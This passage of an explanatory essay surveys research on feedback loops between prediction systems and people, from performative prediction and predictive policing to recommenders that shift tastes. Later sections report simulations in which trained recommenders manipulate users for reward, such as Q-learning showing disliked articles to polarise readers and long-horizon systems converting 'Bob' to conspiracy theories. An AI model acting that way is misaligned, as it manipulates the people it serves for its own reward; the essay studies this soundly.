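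They could decide it, though. In the same example, a penalty of 0.5 leads to an actual watch time of 10 minutes, and a penalty of 2 leads to 3.3 minutes. A company that knew $s$ and $b$ could pick an endpoint and set the penalty to match. Hardt shows that it could learn both numbers by retraining twice and comparing the steps. In the last column of the table, the predictions fall by 3 minutes and then by 1.8. The ratio is 0.6, and multiplying it by $1 + \delta = 2$ gives $b = 1.2$. The stable part, $s$, is then $2 \times (7 - 0.6 \times 10) = 2$. Taste and influence can't be separated using a log from a single model, but they can be separated by comparing successive models, because the influence varies between them. The calculation assumes unlimited data and that $s$ and $b$ stay fixed between rounds.

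Hardt's result is reassuring for feeds, which often need only the order of the videos. If three videos have stable parts of 1, 2 and 3 minutes, with the same feedback of 1.2 and a penalty of 1, their predictions settle at 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75, all wrong but in the right order. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can eliminate a problem's meaningful stable points, but in this simple model it only shrinks them. Hardt also proves that a company can do without the penalty if it rescales all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The predictions then line up with the stable parts however strong the positive feedback is, though stronger feedback slows this down. Hardt concludes that if clicks are 90 per cent display ranking and 10 per cent quality, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. Each round then keeps at most nine tenths of the remaining error,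 so a tenth of the original error may remain after 22 rounds.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models, with fresh human text as the stable part. If human text makes up a tenth of the training data in each round, the distance from the human distribution shrinks by a tenth per round. In practice, samples are finite and errors accumulate, which can cause model collapse, a progressive drift away from the real data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows this drift in a simulation with too little fresh data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes studies in which keeping real data in the training set reduced the problem. However, according to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), researchers disagree about whether accumulating data prevents collapse or only delays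 it.

### When there is no stable point

In Hardt's example, watch time changes gradually with the prediction, but many real decisions have a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. In Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at the cut-off because only students below it get the help.

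An extreme version, which goes back to Perdomo and colleagues, has no stable point. The model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. This could happen at a school if its help always worked and nobody graduated without it. A prediction of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the retrained model predicts 1, which produces an outcome of 0, and so on. Every model in the sequence is as wrong as possible, yet fits the data from the previous round perfectly. The optimal prediction is one half, which is also never right but has a squared error of 0.25 instead of 1.

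Farina and Perdomo get around this by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. Suppose the school retrains on all the outcomes it has collected, not just the latest. Starting from 0, its predictions run 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach 0.5, while the outcomes keep alternating. Now suppose the school keeps every model it has deployed and picks one at random for each student. On average over the data this mixture produces, hardly any fixed model would have done better, so the school has no reason to retrain and the mixture is stable, even though no single model in it is.

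They prove that this works for any online learning algorithm with "no regret", meaning that its average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent, the standard way of training models in small steps, has this property when the loss is convex. A random mixture of the models that such an algorithm has deployed becomes stable however the population responds, so the result doesn't need the assumption of weak influence. But this stability guarantees only that no fixed model would have predicted the resulting data noticeably better. It doesn't determine what those data look like or whether anyone is happy with them. Students' results, for example, could still swing from year to year.

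This requires a large number of deployments. In their other paper, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted error. They also show that for high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case. They have in mind a platform that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. ByteDance and Kuaishou send out updated parameters far more often, but their models have enormous numbers of parameters, and the proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks generally lack.

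### Runaway feedback

In all these examples the prediction changes how people behave, but a loop can also go wrong when behaviour stays the same and the model affects only where the data come from. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Their model has one police officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each neighbourhood. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

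Suppose first that both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The police might end up spending four fifths of their time in one of two neighbourhoods with equal crime rates, with records that seem to justify it.

Now suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in the first neighbourhood and an 11 per cent chance in the second. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so the second should get 52.4 per cent of them. In the long run it gets all of them, with probability 1, even if the first neighbourhood had a large head start. The same would happen to two videos with click rates of 10 and 11 per cent if a feed showed them in proportion to past clicks. Every patrol also went to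 the busier area when the urn model was simulated with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, although that area's correct share was 56.7 per cent.

Calls from residents help because they come from both neighbourhoods, wherever the officer is. If reported crimes carry half the weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the second neighbourhood 53.6 per cent of patrols, which is nearly right. But this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and there is considerable evidence that they don't. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities used, and found that its predictions remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in the data.

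Their correction is to discard some of the records. If the police spend 90 per cent of their time in one neighbourhood and 10 per cent in another, the software should ignore 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in the first and 10 per cent of those they discover in the second. The remaining records are then proportional to the crime rates. This works like propensity weighting, except that it deletes records at random instead of giving them smaller weights. It is wasteful, because with patrols split 90 to 10 and equal crime rates, only 18 per cent of the discovered crimes are kept, but it needs no access to the inner workings of the software. In the simulations, the corrected version of PredPol fluctuated around the right allocation, with considerable noise. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may no longer work if crime reports themselves are skewed.

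The urn is a difficult case for Hardt's principle. The crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent don't depend on the patrols, so the signal is stable, but the loop still loses it. The urn stores counts, which grow with the number of patrols just as click totals grow with the number of showings. Hardt's model instead estimates an average outcome for each kind of item, so how often an item appears doesn't matter as long as none disappears entirely. A stable signal therefore helps only a system that measures it properly and keeps collecting data about the options it currently ranks low.

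### When does taste supply a stable part?

Even with good measurement, retraining reliably preserves the order of the videos only if feedback is about equally strong for all of them. A dance craze might have 2 independent minutes of watch time and feedback of 0.5, because people join in with whatever is prominent, while a repair tutorial has 3 independent minutes and no feedback. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 4 minutes for the craze and 3 for the tutorial, so the craze ranks first despite having fewer independent minutes. Hardt derives the formula for such uneven feedback and notes that the result may no longer point in the direction of the stable signal, which here is the independent minutes. A penalty of 1 happens to restore the order in this example, with predictions of 1.33 for the craze and 1.5 for the tutorial. But both predictions are then only half the actual watch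 time, so a company that chooses its models for accuracy has a reason to remove the penalty again.

A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to have a taste that the system did not produce. The languages our viewer understands and the old bicycle in her shed don't depend on the app, but her fondness for a presenter she first came across in the feed may. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "individual feedback loop" for cases where a decision changes the person herself in this way. Farina and Perdomo assume that forecasts on social media shape people's true preferences. To the extent that they do, some of what looks like $s$ over a week will turn out to be $b$ over a year.

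Hardt allows the stable part to drift. With enough damping, the effect of the starting point still fades and retraining follows the drift, though it may never settle. But the company can no longer work out its own influence from two rounds of retraining, because a change in taste between the rounds looks the same as feedback. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) describe a general trade-off in *Performative Learning Theory*: the more a model affects data, the less it can learn from it.

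If no part of the outcome is independent of the model, Hardt's theorems no longer apply. With $s = 0$ and a large enough penalty, his equations reduce every prediction to zero. If the company instead rescales the predictions each round, and feedback is equal across videos, the ranking never changes. Such a feed would keep showing people whatever its first model ranked highest, and the data from each round would be consistent with that ranking.

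Most tastes probably have some independent part, so this extreme may be rare. But Hardt's result requires only that this part be independent of the model, which doesn't guarantee that it reflects quality. He suggests that the stable part of watch time might represent how good a video is, though it might equally represent what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Tired people find a moreish video hard to stop watching whatever the model predicts, so repeated retraining would pick up moreishness as reliably as quality.

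## What happens when users learn at the same time as the system?

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not cover a viewer whose tastes change as she watches, because her response to Friday's feed depends on what she saw on Monday. She and the app learn from each other, and the outcome depends on how fast each learns.

### Two learners in two lines

A model of two lines is enough to illustrate this, although it doesn't describe any real feed. Let $u$ be the share of bicycle films that the viewer would like to see, and $s$ the share that the app shows her. In each round her interest moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards what she sees, and the app moves a fraction $b$ of the way towards her interest:

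$$u_{t+1} = u_t + a(s_t - u_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + b(u_t - s_t).$$

Subtracting one line from the other shows that each round multiplies the gap between $s$ and $u$ by $1-a-b$. The gap therefore vanishes as long as $a+b$ lies between 0 and 2. Meanwhile the sum $bu + as$ never changes, because the first term gains $ab(s-u)$ in each round and the second loses the same amount. Once $u$ and $s$ are equal, $a+b$ times their common value must still be $bu_0 + as_0$, so both end at

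$$\frac{b\,u_0 + a\,s_0}{a+b}.$$

Suppose that the viewer starts with an interest of 0.4.

| | $a$ | $b$ | App's first guess | Both end at | Gap after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast app, slow viewer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.00003 |
| Slow app, impressionable viewer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.002 |
| The same, with a different guess | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.002 |

The viewer covers a fraction $a/(a+b)$ of the initial distance, which is a sixth in the top row and three quarters in the others. This fraction depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. The app's first guess might be just an average over other people her age, yet part of it stays in her taste permanently. An engineer who monitors prediction error would not notice this, because the error measures the app's distance from her present interest, and that distance falls to zero in every row, however far her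 interest has moved.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, found the same blind spot in a more realistic model. Their recommender treats tastes as fixed, while the user's tastes shift towards each item it recommends. At every resting point of the model, the algorithm's estimate still equals the user's tastes. Where the resting points lie depends on how often the algorithm recommends its top-rated items. If it recommends at random, every user's tastes drift to the average of all the items, whatever she liked at first. If it nearly always recommends its top-rated item, there can be several resting points, and the user's early reactions help determine which one she reaches.

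In both models, nothing pulls tastes back to where they started. Suppose the viewer in the illustration also moves 2 per cent of the way back to her original 0.4 in each round. Her interest can then settle only at 0.4, because once the app shows her exactly what she wants, only the pull of her old taste still moves her. But the return is slow. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, her interest climbs to about 0.61 within ten rounds and is still above 0.5 after 150.

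### The price of moderation in clicks

A lasting original opinion protects the user only if the app tries to match it. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, studied a news recommender that tries to collect clicks instead. Their reader has an opinion $o$ between −1 and 1 on some issue, and each article takes one side, $p = -1$ or $p = 1$. After each headline her new opinion is a weighted average,

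$$o_{t+1} = \alpha\,o_0 + \beta\,o_t + \gamma\,p_t,$$

in which $o_0$ is her original opinion and the three weights add up to 1. She clicks with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 o p$, so a reader at 0.6 clicks on 80 per cent of the articles on her side and 20 per cent of the others. The recommender compares the click rates of the two sides so far. It shows the weaker side with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the stronger side the rest of the time.

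A reader at 0.3 leans only slightly towards the positive side, but that is enough to make positive articles the better bet, so she gets little else. If the positive side stays ahead, her expected opinion settles at

$$\frac{\alpha\,o_0 + \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}.$$

If the negative side stays ahead, the plus sign becomes a minus. For a reader who starts at 0.3, with $\alpha = \gamma = 0.15$, the formulas of Rossi and colleagues give:

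| Chance of showing the weaker side | Positive side ahead: opinion | Click rate | Negative side ahead: opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 60% | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |

The same reader can end up on either side of the issue, and a few early clicks may determine which. In this model, the feed influences her at every setting. Even a random feed moves her halfway to neutral, because its news is balanced.

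The company can adjust $\varepsilon$ to shift readers' opinions less, but it then loses many of the extra clicks. For a reader who starts out neutral, the shift in her opinion is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$, while the extra clicks are proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Halving the shift therefore eliminates three quarters of the extra clicks.

Rossi and colleagues assume that every headline influences the reader's opinion equally, even if she disagrees with it or doesn't open the article. Her confirmation bias affects only what she clicks on. These assumptions are cautious, because any bias the loop adds to her opinion must then come through the recommendations. Less realistically, the model leaves out the influence of friends and other news sources.

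### When interest feeds on itself

In that model, opinions move outwards and then stop. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines when they would keep moving. The paper distinguishes filter bubbles, in which the system shows a user only a narrow selection, from echo chambers, in which repeated exposure strengthens her interest in something or her dislike of it. People often confuse the two.

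Showing a user the same item over and over isolates the echo chamber from the effect of the recommender's choices. In the simplest version of the model, each showing changes her interest from $\mu$ to $(1+k)\mu + b$. If $k$ is 0.05, a strong interest grows by about 5 per cent with each showing, without limit, and a strong dislike deepens in the same way. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, perhaps because she gets bored, her interest settles at $-b/k$ as the showings continue.

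Users' real reactions are partly random, and Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems for this case. They call a user's interest weakly degenerate if it strays arbitrarily far from where it began, even if it sometimes comes back. This happens if her interest always has some chance of rising at the next showing when it is above some threshold, and some chance of falling when it is below. From any point within a given range, a long enough run of rises or falls would carry her interest out of that range. The chance of such a run is small but never shrinks to nothing, so with endless showings one eventually happens. The condition is mild enough to cover an interest that fluctuates around a fixed level, provided the fluctuations have no maximum size.

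Strong degeneracy is closer to what people fear, because the interest moves off in one direction and never returns. It requires a maximum step size, and it requires that once an interest or dislike is strong enough, each showing pushes it further out by at least some fixed amount on average. The second condition is an assumption about people, and the theorem does not establish whether it is true.

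If a user's interests drift to extremes whatever she is shown, the recommender can only change how fast this happens. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user over 5,000 rounds, with five of 100 items on show at a time. A recommender with perfect knowledge of her current interests drove them to extremes faster than two standard methods that had to learn from her clicks, so better prediction made the problem worse. Random recommendations also drove her interests to extremes, but much more slowly. Adding a little noise to the perfect recommender sped up the drift further, because it led to items that reinforced themselves faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

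As a remedy, they recommend continual exploration together with a steady supply of new items, so that no single item has to appear forever. In the simulations, new items alone were not enough, because the perfectly informed recommender kept showing the same top-ranked items. The remedy may also be hard to apply to a video feed, because an "item" in the model can be a whole category. Thousands of new bicycle films arrive all the time, but they all belong to the same category.

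Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that the items in this model are unrelated, whereas a real recommender uses a viewer's reaction to one bicycle film to predict her reaction to the next. They analyse matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and predicts a like from how well the two lists match. Their central assumption is that the user's tastes are always a little more extreme than her profile, so she likes well-matched items somewhat more often than the system predicts and badly matched ones somewhat less often.

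Under the formula of Kalimeris and colleagues, when user sensitivity is low and the system predicts a 62 per cent probability that a user will like an item, the true probability is 69 per cent. If the system corrects its prediction to 69, the true figure becomes 75, and each further correction shifts her preference again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items are varied enough, this shifting would stop only for a user with no preferences at all, and even that state is unstable because the slightest preference grows from round to round. In their simulations, even when only one item in a thousand was of a problematic type, a user with some initial leaning towards it got more and more of it, by way of borderline items.

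Smaller updates to the user's profile slowed this amplification, but in the two-line illustration a slower app moves the viewer further. The results differ because in the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, each shift in the user's behaviour starts from the system's estimate of her, so she cannot move far beyond a profile that stays fixed, whereas the viewer in the illustration responds to what is on the screen. Whether slower updates would protect real people depends on which model describes them better.

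Kalimeris and colleagues, three of whom worked at Facebook, also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users whose feeds had averaged more than 25 per cent borderline nudity over a week, which Facebook's rules allow. For 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

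So the feed had been showing these people more borderline videos than was good even for engagement. But the experiment did not measure anyone's tastes, and a recommender that had wrongly estimated a fixed taste could have produced the same result. The experiment therefore supports the remedy better than it supports the theory of amplification.

### The slower learner leads

Speed also matters when people try to outwit an algorithm. In game theory, a leader moves first, knowing that the follower will make its best response. Researchers had usually assumed that whoever deploys the model leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that which side leads depends on who updates more often.

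In one of their examples, a spam filter stays in place for months, so spammers have time to tailor their emails to it and the filter's owner leads. If the owner instead retrains it every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. The old filter hardly matters to them, because their success depends on how many emails get through after retraining. They do best to choose emails that cause the filter to change in their favour the most. More generally, the faster side has time to find its best response between any two moves of the slower side. If the slower side learns from experience, play approaches the outcome in which the slower side leads.

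Both sides can be better off if the people lead and the algorithm follows, even though leading sounds like an advantage. Zrnic and colleagues prove this for two standard prediction methods. For example, a bank might predict repayment from a feature that applicants, as a group, can inflate by up to 2 units.

| | Bank leads | Applicants lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation by applicants | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the bank gives the feature (true weight 1) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
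| Gain in applicants' scores | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Bank's avoidable error | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When the bank commits first, applicants inflate the feature as much as they can. The bank expects this and gives the feature little weight. When the applicants commit first, they hold back, because further inflation would make the bank discount the feature even more. If the limit on inflation is 1 unit or less, the result is the same whichever side commits first.

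ByteDance and Kuaishou can update parts of their models within minutes, while a taste probably takes weeks or longer to form, so on this account the viewer leads and the feed follows. However, a leader benefits only by learning how the other side reacts. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage, and came back when fares had surged. Some people deliberately train their feed in a similar way, but a viewer who just watches what she likes makes no use of her position as leader.

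The theorem also requires one side to update much faster than the other, and in the simulations the faster side made 100 or 200 updates between two updates by the slower side. A company can be faster than its viewers but slower than the people who make its videos. Its feed reacts to a viewer at once, but a rule such as Kuaishou's seven-second threshold may last long enough for video makers to learn it and adapt, which would make the company the leader in relation to them.

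### People who learn from a biased machine

All these models assume that people learn from a system in some particular way. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants to test whether they do.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants said "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65 per cent of new groups as "more sad".

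The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3-point bias, it classified every group of faces as sad. If the faces carry no usable information about the label, the best prediction is always the slightly more common answer.

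Next, new participants judged the faces themselves, saw a partner's answer and could then change their own. The researchers varied both who the partner was and who participants believed it was, with 50 people in each condition. The table shows how often participants answered "more sad" before seeing their partner's answer, at the beginning and end of six blocks.

| Actual partner | What participants believed | First block | Last block | Changed answer after disagreement |
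|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| Human | Human | 51.5% on average, no significant trend | | 11.3% |

With the AI, participants averaged 56.3 per cent over all six blocks, up from 49.9 per cent beforehand, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations. They answered before seeing the AI's answer for each face, so they were not just copying it. Human partners who had learned from the original answers did not amplify the bias, and the people paired with them did not become significantly more biased. The AI had more influence than the human partners partly because its answers were more lopsided and partly because people deferred to answers labelled as coming from an AI.

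In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high, their estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6 before (an effect of 0.28 standard deviations). In a follow-up with 50 people who worked only with this algorithm, the average overestimate reached 5 points (0.72 standard deviations). Working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The accurate and biased algorithms had equally large effects, although participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

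The third experiment, with 100 people, used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for a financial manager, the model produced a white man 85 per cent of the time. Before seeing these pictures, participants picked the white man from six faces as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32 per cent of trials. Afterwards they did so in 38 per cent. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

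These results are good evidence that a machine can exaggerate a human bias and pass it on. But they cover only one pass through the loop. The people who received the advice were not the people who supplied the training data, and nobody retrained the network on the judgements it had influenced. The researchers also did not test whether the bias lasts.

### Which assumptions about taste have evidence?

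The best-supported assumption is that people move towards what they see. By the last block, the participants who knew they were working with the AI had moved about three quarters of the way from their original answers to the AI's. The viewer in the two-line illustration would behave in roughly the same way if the app did not change. The evidence is still indirect, because the faces and dots have correct answers, and it makes sense for people to defer to a partner they believe is more accurate. They have no comparable reason to defer to a feed about whether bicycles are interesting.

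Rossi and colleagues also cite some support for their averaging rule, from experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after a discussion, both face to face and online. These experiments support the direction of the movement but do not give values for the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so Rossi and colleagues tried 116 combinations. Lankireddy and colleagues assume that recommendations affect users less as they gain experience. They cite a 1999 study by Hoeffler and Ariely, on the grounds that first experiences influence preferences most and established preferences tend to stabilise. If that holds for feeds, the first guess about a new user matters more than anything the system learns about her later.

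The evidence that interest reinforces itself is much weaker. Kalimeris and colleagues justify their formula by intuition and by its resemblance to formulas in models of political opinion. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which both the recommendations and the films people went on to rate became less varied over time. However, a narrower choice of films could produce that pattern without any change in taste. Jiang and colleagues also note that studies of political news have had conflicting results. Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased with practice, but on average they never became more biased than the machine they were learning from.

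Boredom would have the opposite effect, but these models mostly leave it out. In the simplest version of Jiang and colleagues' model, boredom would make $k$ negative and eliminate the runaway. The sign of $k$ may well differ from one taste to another. After watching twenty of each, a viewer might want more restoration films but no more dance crazes.

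## Does the system have a reason to change its users?

In most of the models so far, the recommender gains nothing by changing a viewer's tastes. It shows her what it predicts she will like now, and any change in her tastes is a side effect. But some systems can get more reward by changing her. Suppose thousands of dance videos arrive every day, but only a few films about restoring bicycles. A viewer who loves dance videos is easier to supply, so an app that is rewarded for her viewing over the next six months would score higher if it led her to love them. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it, because training favours whatever raises the reward signal, the number computed from her behaviour.

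Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, suggest a test for whether a system exploits its influence on users or merely tracks their tastes. The test compares the real system with one trained the same way in a hypothetical world where recommendations don't affect what people later want. If the two systems would make different recommendations in some situation, the real one is exploiting its influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. The test can give false positives, because a system that merely tracks tastes would see different data in the hypothetical world, and its recommendations might differ for that reason alone. The test is also hard to run on a real platform, because researchers can switch off the influence only in a simulation.

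### Incentives that training can miss

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They worry that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making its users easier to predict, as in performative prediction. They don't consider such shifts bad in themselves, since a system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts.

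They use three terms for how an incentive relates to what a system learns:

- An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score.
- It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way.

If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, for example, the system has an incentive to drive the rest away. This incentive stays hidden from an algorithm that never detects its own effect on who comes back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the algorithm may not act on it, because working out which videos drive people away could be too hard.

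Krueger and colleagues built a small prediction problem to test which algorithms reveal such incentives. At each step, the system predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. If its predictions didn't affect later numbers, the best prediction for both would be zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will have no variance at the next step. If both variances are normally 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number at every step adds about 0.25 to the loss on that number and removes the whole loss on the second, for an average total of about 1.25.

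Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it did not use this opportunity. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current loss, and the current loss on the first number is always lowest when the prediction is zero. The benefit of a nonzero prediction comes one step later, in the loss on a different number, so it never affects the adjustment.

Population-based training often failed. This method trains many copies of a system in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy still learns by gradient descent, but its predictions fluctuate. A copy that happens to stay above 0.5 has a lower loss at the next comparison, so the method keeps and duplicates it. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. Only the training method had changed, and the loss function was the same throughout.

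Making a system short-sighted can also be harder than it sounds. In a second test, cooperating reduced the immediate reward by half a point and raised the next step's reward by one point. Krueger and colleagues set a standard algorithm, Q-learning, to count only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. In three of five runs, it still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The algorithm usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. Its estimate of the immediate reward for cooperating was therefore inflated by the point earned from cooperating at the step before.

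Their remedy, context swapping, moves each copy to a different environment at every step, so whichever copy arrives next gets the benefit of its behaviour. This returned the results of both tests nearly to normal, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

It did not work well in the third experiment, a simulated news recommender. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also shifted interests further and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Compared with ordinary training at the same level of accuracy, it caused larger shifts only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and smaller ones when accuracy was low. If that pattern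 holds elsewhere, a recommender may look harmless mainly because its predictions are inaccurate.

### Rewards that arrive later

Population-based training rewarded delayed effects by accident, but reinforcement learning often does so by design. It trains a system to choose actions that raise the total reward over a number of steps, called the horizon. A recommender with a horizon of one step picks the video most likely to be clicked now. With a longer horizon, it can pick videos that get fewer clicks today but lead to more next week.

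*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used a simulation to compare a recommender that has a long horizon with one that has a shorter horizon. The simulation represents each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and the users all start close together. In some other parts of the circle, people choose less randomly, so a recommender can engage them more reliably. Both recommenders moved users away from their original tastes, but the one with the long horizon moved them much further and gathered them in one place.

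Carroll and colleagues then scored the items that users had chosen in two more ways, by the users' original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

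The second recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that would have had negative value to them at the start. Training on all three scores prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political news feed that recommends 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Based on research into polarisation on social media, they assumed that users who see articles from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own. The feed can therefore gain clicks overall by first showing a user articles she is unlikely to click on. One of their left-wing users clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. Suppose that seven right-wing articles raised her left-wing click rate to 60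 per cent. The feed would then get 0.7 clicks from those seven and 13.8 from the 23 left-wing articles that followed, or 14.5 in all.

Q-learning found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles that they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to centrists, whom it could not polarise.

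The manipulative strategy gained few extra clicks. A crude alternative that picked sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one got about as many. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a nearly harmless one worked about as well. The result could equally reassure a company, which would lose little by forbidding the manipulative strategy if it could recognise it.

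### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that what counts as a good result is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, each action moves the world from one state to another and earns a reward. The paper's version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a person's current state of mind, which determines how she would score any action. The system's actions can change that state of mind.

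In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original self. The original Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10, while the converted Bob scores the same two actions at 100 and −100. Recommenders count each click when it happens, so in effect they use Bob's scores at that moment. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing then earns $10H$, and showing him conspiracy theories every time earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$.

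| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

At any horizon above 2, the best strategy is to convert Bob. He objects strongly at the start, but that objection counts only once and is outweighed by his approval at every later step.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person can change in only one way and never changes back. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, every optimal strategy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. This holds however much reward is lost at first, because the higher reward afterwards eventually makes up for the loss.

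Even if the converted Bob really gains 100 at every step, that justifies converting him only if the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale. If the original Bob knew how the system added up the scores, he could exaggerate his objection to −1,000, and the converted Bob could exaggerate his approval in return. No obvious fact determines how many of one Bob's points are worth one of the other's.

Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but it can do harm elsewhere. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users distrust the feed later, so a one-step recommender is rewarded for showing it, while one with a longer horizon would take the later loss into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also reward a recommender for building up a habit that takes weeks to form. To choose a safe horizon, a company would have to know which kinds of influence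 are possible on its platform and how soon each one increases the system's reward.

### Whose preferences should count?

One alternative is to score everything by the person's initial preferences, so that changing them cannot improve the score. This protects the original Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best strategy is to keep him one. If he later happened to stop believing the theories, the system would convert him back, against his wishes at the time. Asking him again every few months might not help, because the converted Bob would confirm that he wants more.

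Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences can even give a system a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although a poet's life would make him miserable. A system that scores by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

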